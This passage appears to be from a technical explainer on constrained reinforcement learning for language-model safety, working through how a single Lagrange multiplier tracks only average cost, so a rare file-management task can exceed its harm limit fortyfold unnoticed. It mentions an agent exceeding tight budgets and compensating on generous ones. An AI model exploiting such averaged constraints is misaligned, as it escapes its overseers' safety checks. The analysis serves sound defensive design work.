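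Suppose the original model gives a harmful but helpful answer half the time, with R = 2 and C = 1, and otherwise refuses, with R = C = 0. With β = 1 and a cost limit of 0.1, the harmful answer may appear 10% of the time. This requires exp(2 − λ) = 1/9, so λ = 4.2. If a new reward model raises the harmful answer's R to 5, the same calculation gives λ = 7.2 and needs no responses from the new policy.

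The method uses this λ when the model generates responses, but the result could also serve as a warm start for further training. The method depends on accurate scores and on a sample that contains the harmful responses that matter. A type of harm that appears once in 10,000 responses will usually be missing from a sample of 1,000.

### A rare risky task in a mixed batch

Language-model training usually mixes many kinds of task in each batch. As in the earlier example of two equally frequent tasks, a single λ responds only to the average cost. The rarer a task is, the further its cost can exceed the limit without raising λ. Suppose an agent answers questions in 98% of episodes and manages a user's files in the other 2%. The cost is 1 if the agent takes a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.01, or 1% of episodes. An update to the file tool then makes the agent far more likely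 to delete the wrong files.

| Task | Share of episodes | Harmful actions before the update | Harmful actions after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 98% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Managing files | 2% | 1% | 40% |
| Whole batch | 100% | 0.22% | 0.996% |

After the update, the agent exceeds the limit fortyfold on file tasks, but the average for the whole batch is still just below 1%, so λ does not rise, and if it was above zero, it continues to fall. Faster or better-damped control would make no difference, because the controller receives no error to correct.

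Lamb and colleagues make the same point about budgets. With a pooled constraint, an agent can exceed tight budgets and compensate on generous ones. Their separate multipliers address this, as would a stored multiplier for each task. However, a rare task provides little data for updating its own multiplier. A batch of 64 episodes has a 27% chance of containing no file tasks, and usually contains only one or two otherwise. With a step size of 0.1 and no change in the agent's behaviour, the file multiplier would need about 35 batches to rise by 1, and the agent would take about 18 harmful actions in that time. Sampling file tasks more often would speed this up, but the designer would need to run the extra episodes where no real files were at risk.

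Another remedy is to limit the frequency of failures instead of their average size. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) does this for supervised fine-tuning by allowing at most 5% of safety examples to worsen by more than a set amount. Each update computes the necessary correction afresh, as in CPO, so no multiplier lags behind. But a 5% allowance over the whole batch would still let the agent fail on every file task, since those make up only 2% of episodes. To protect a rare task, the designer has to measure its failures separately.
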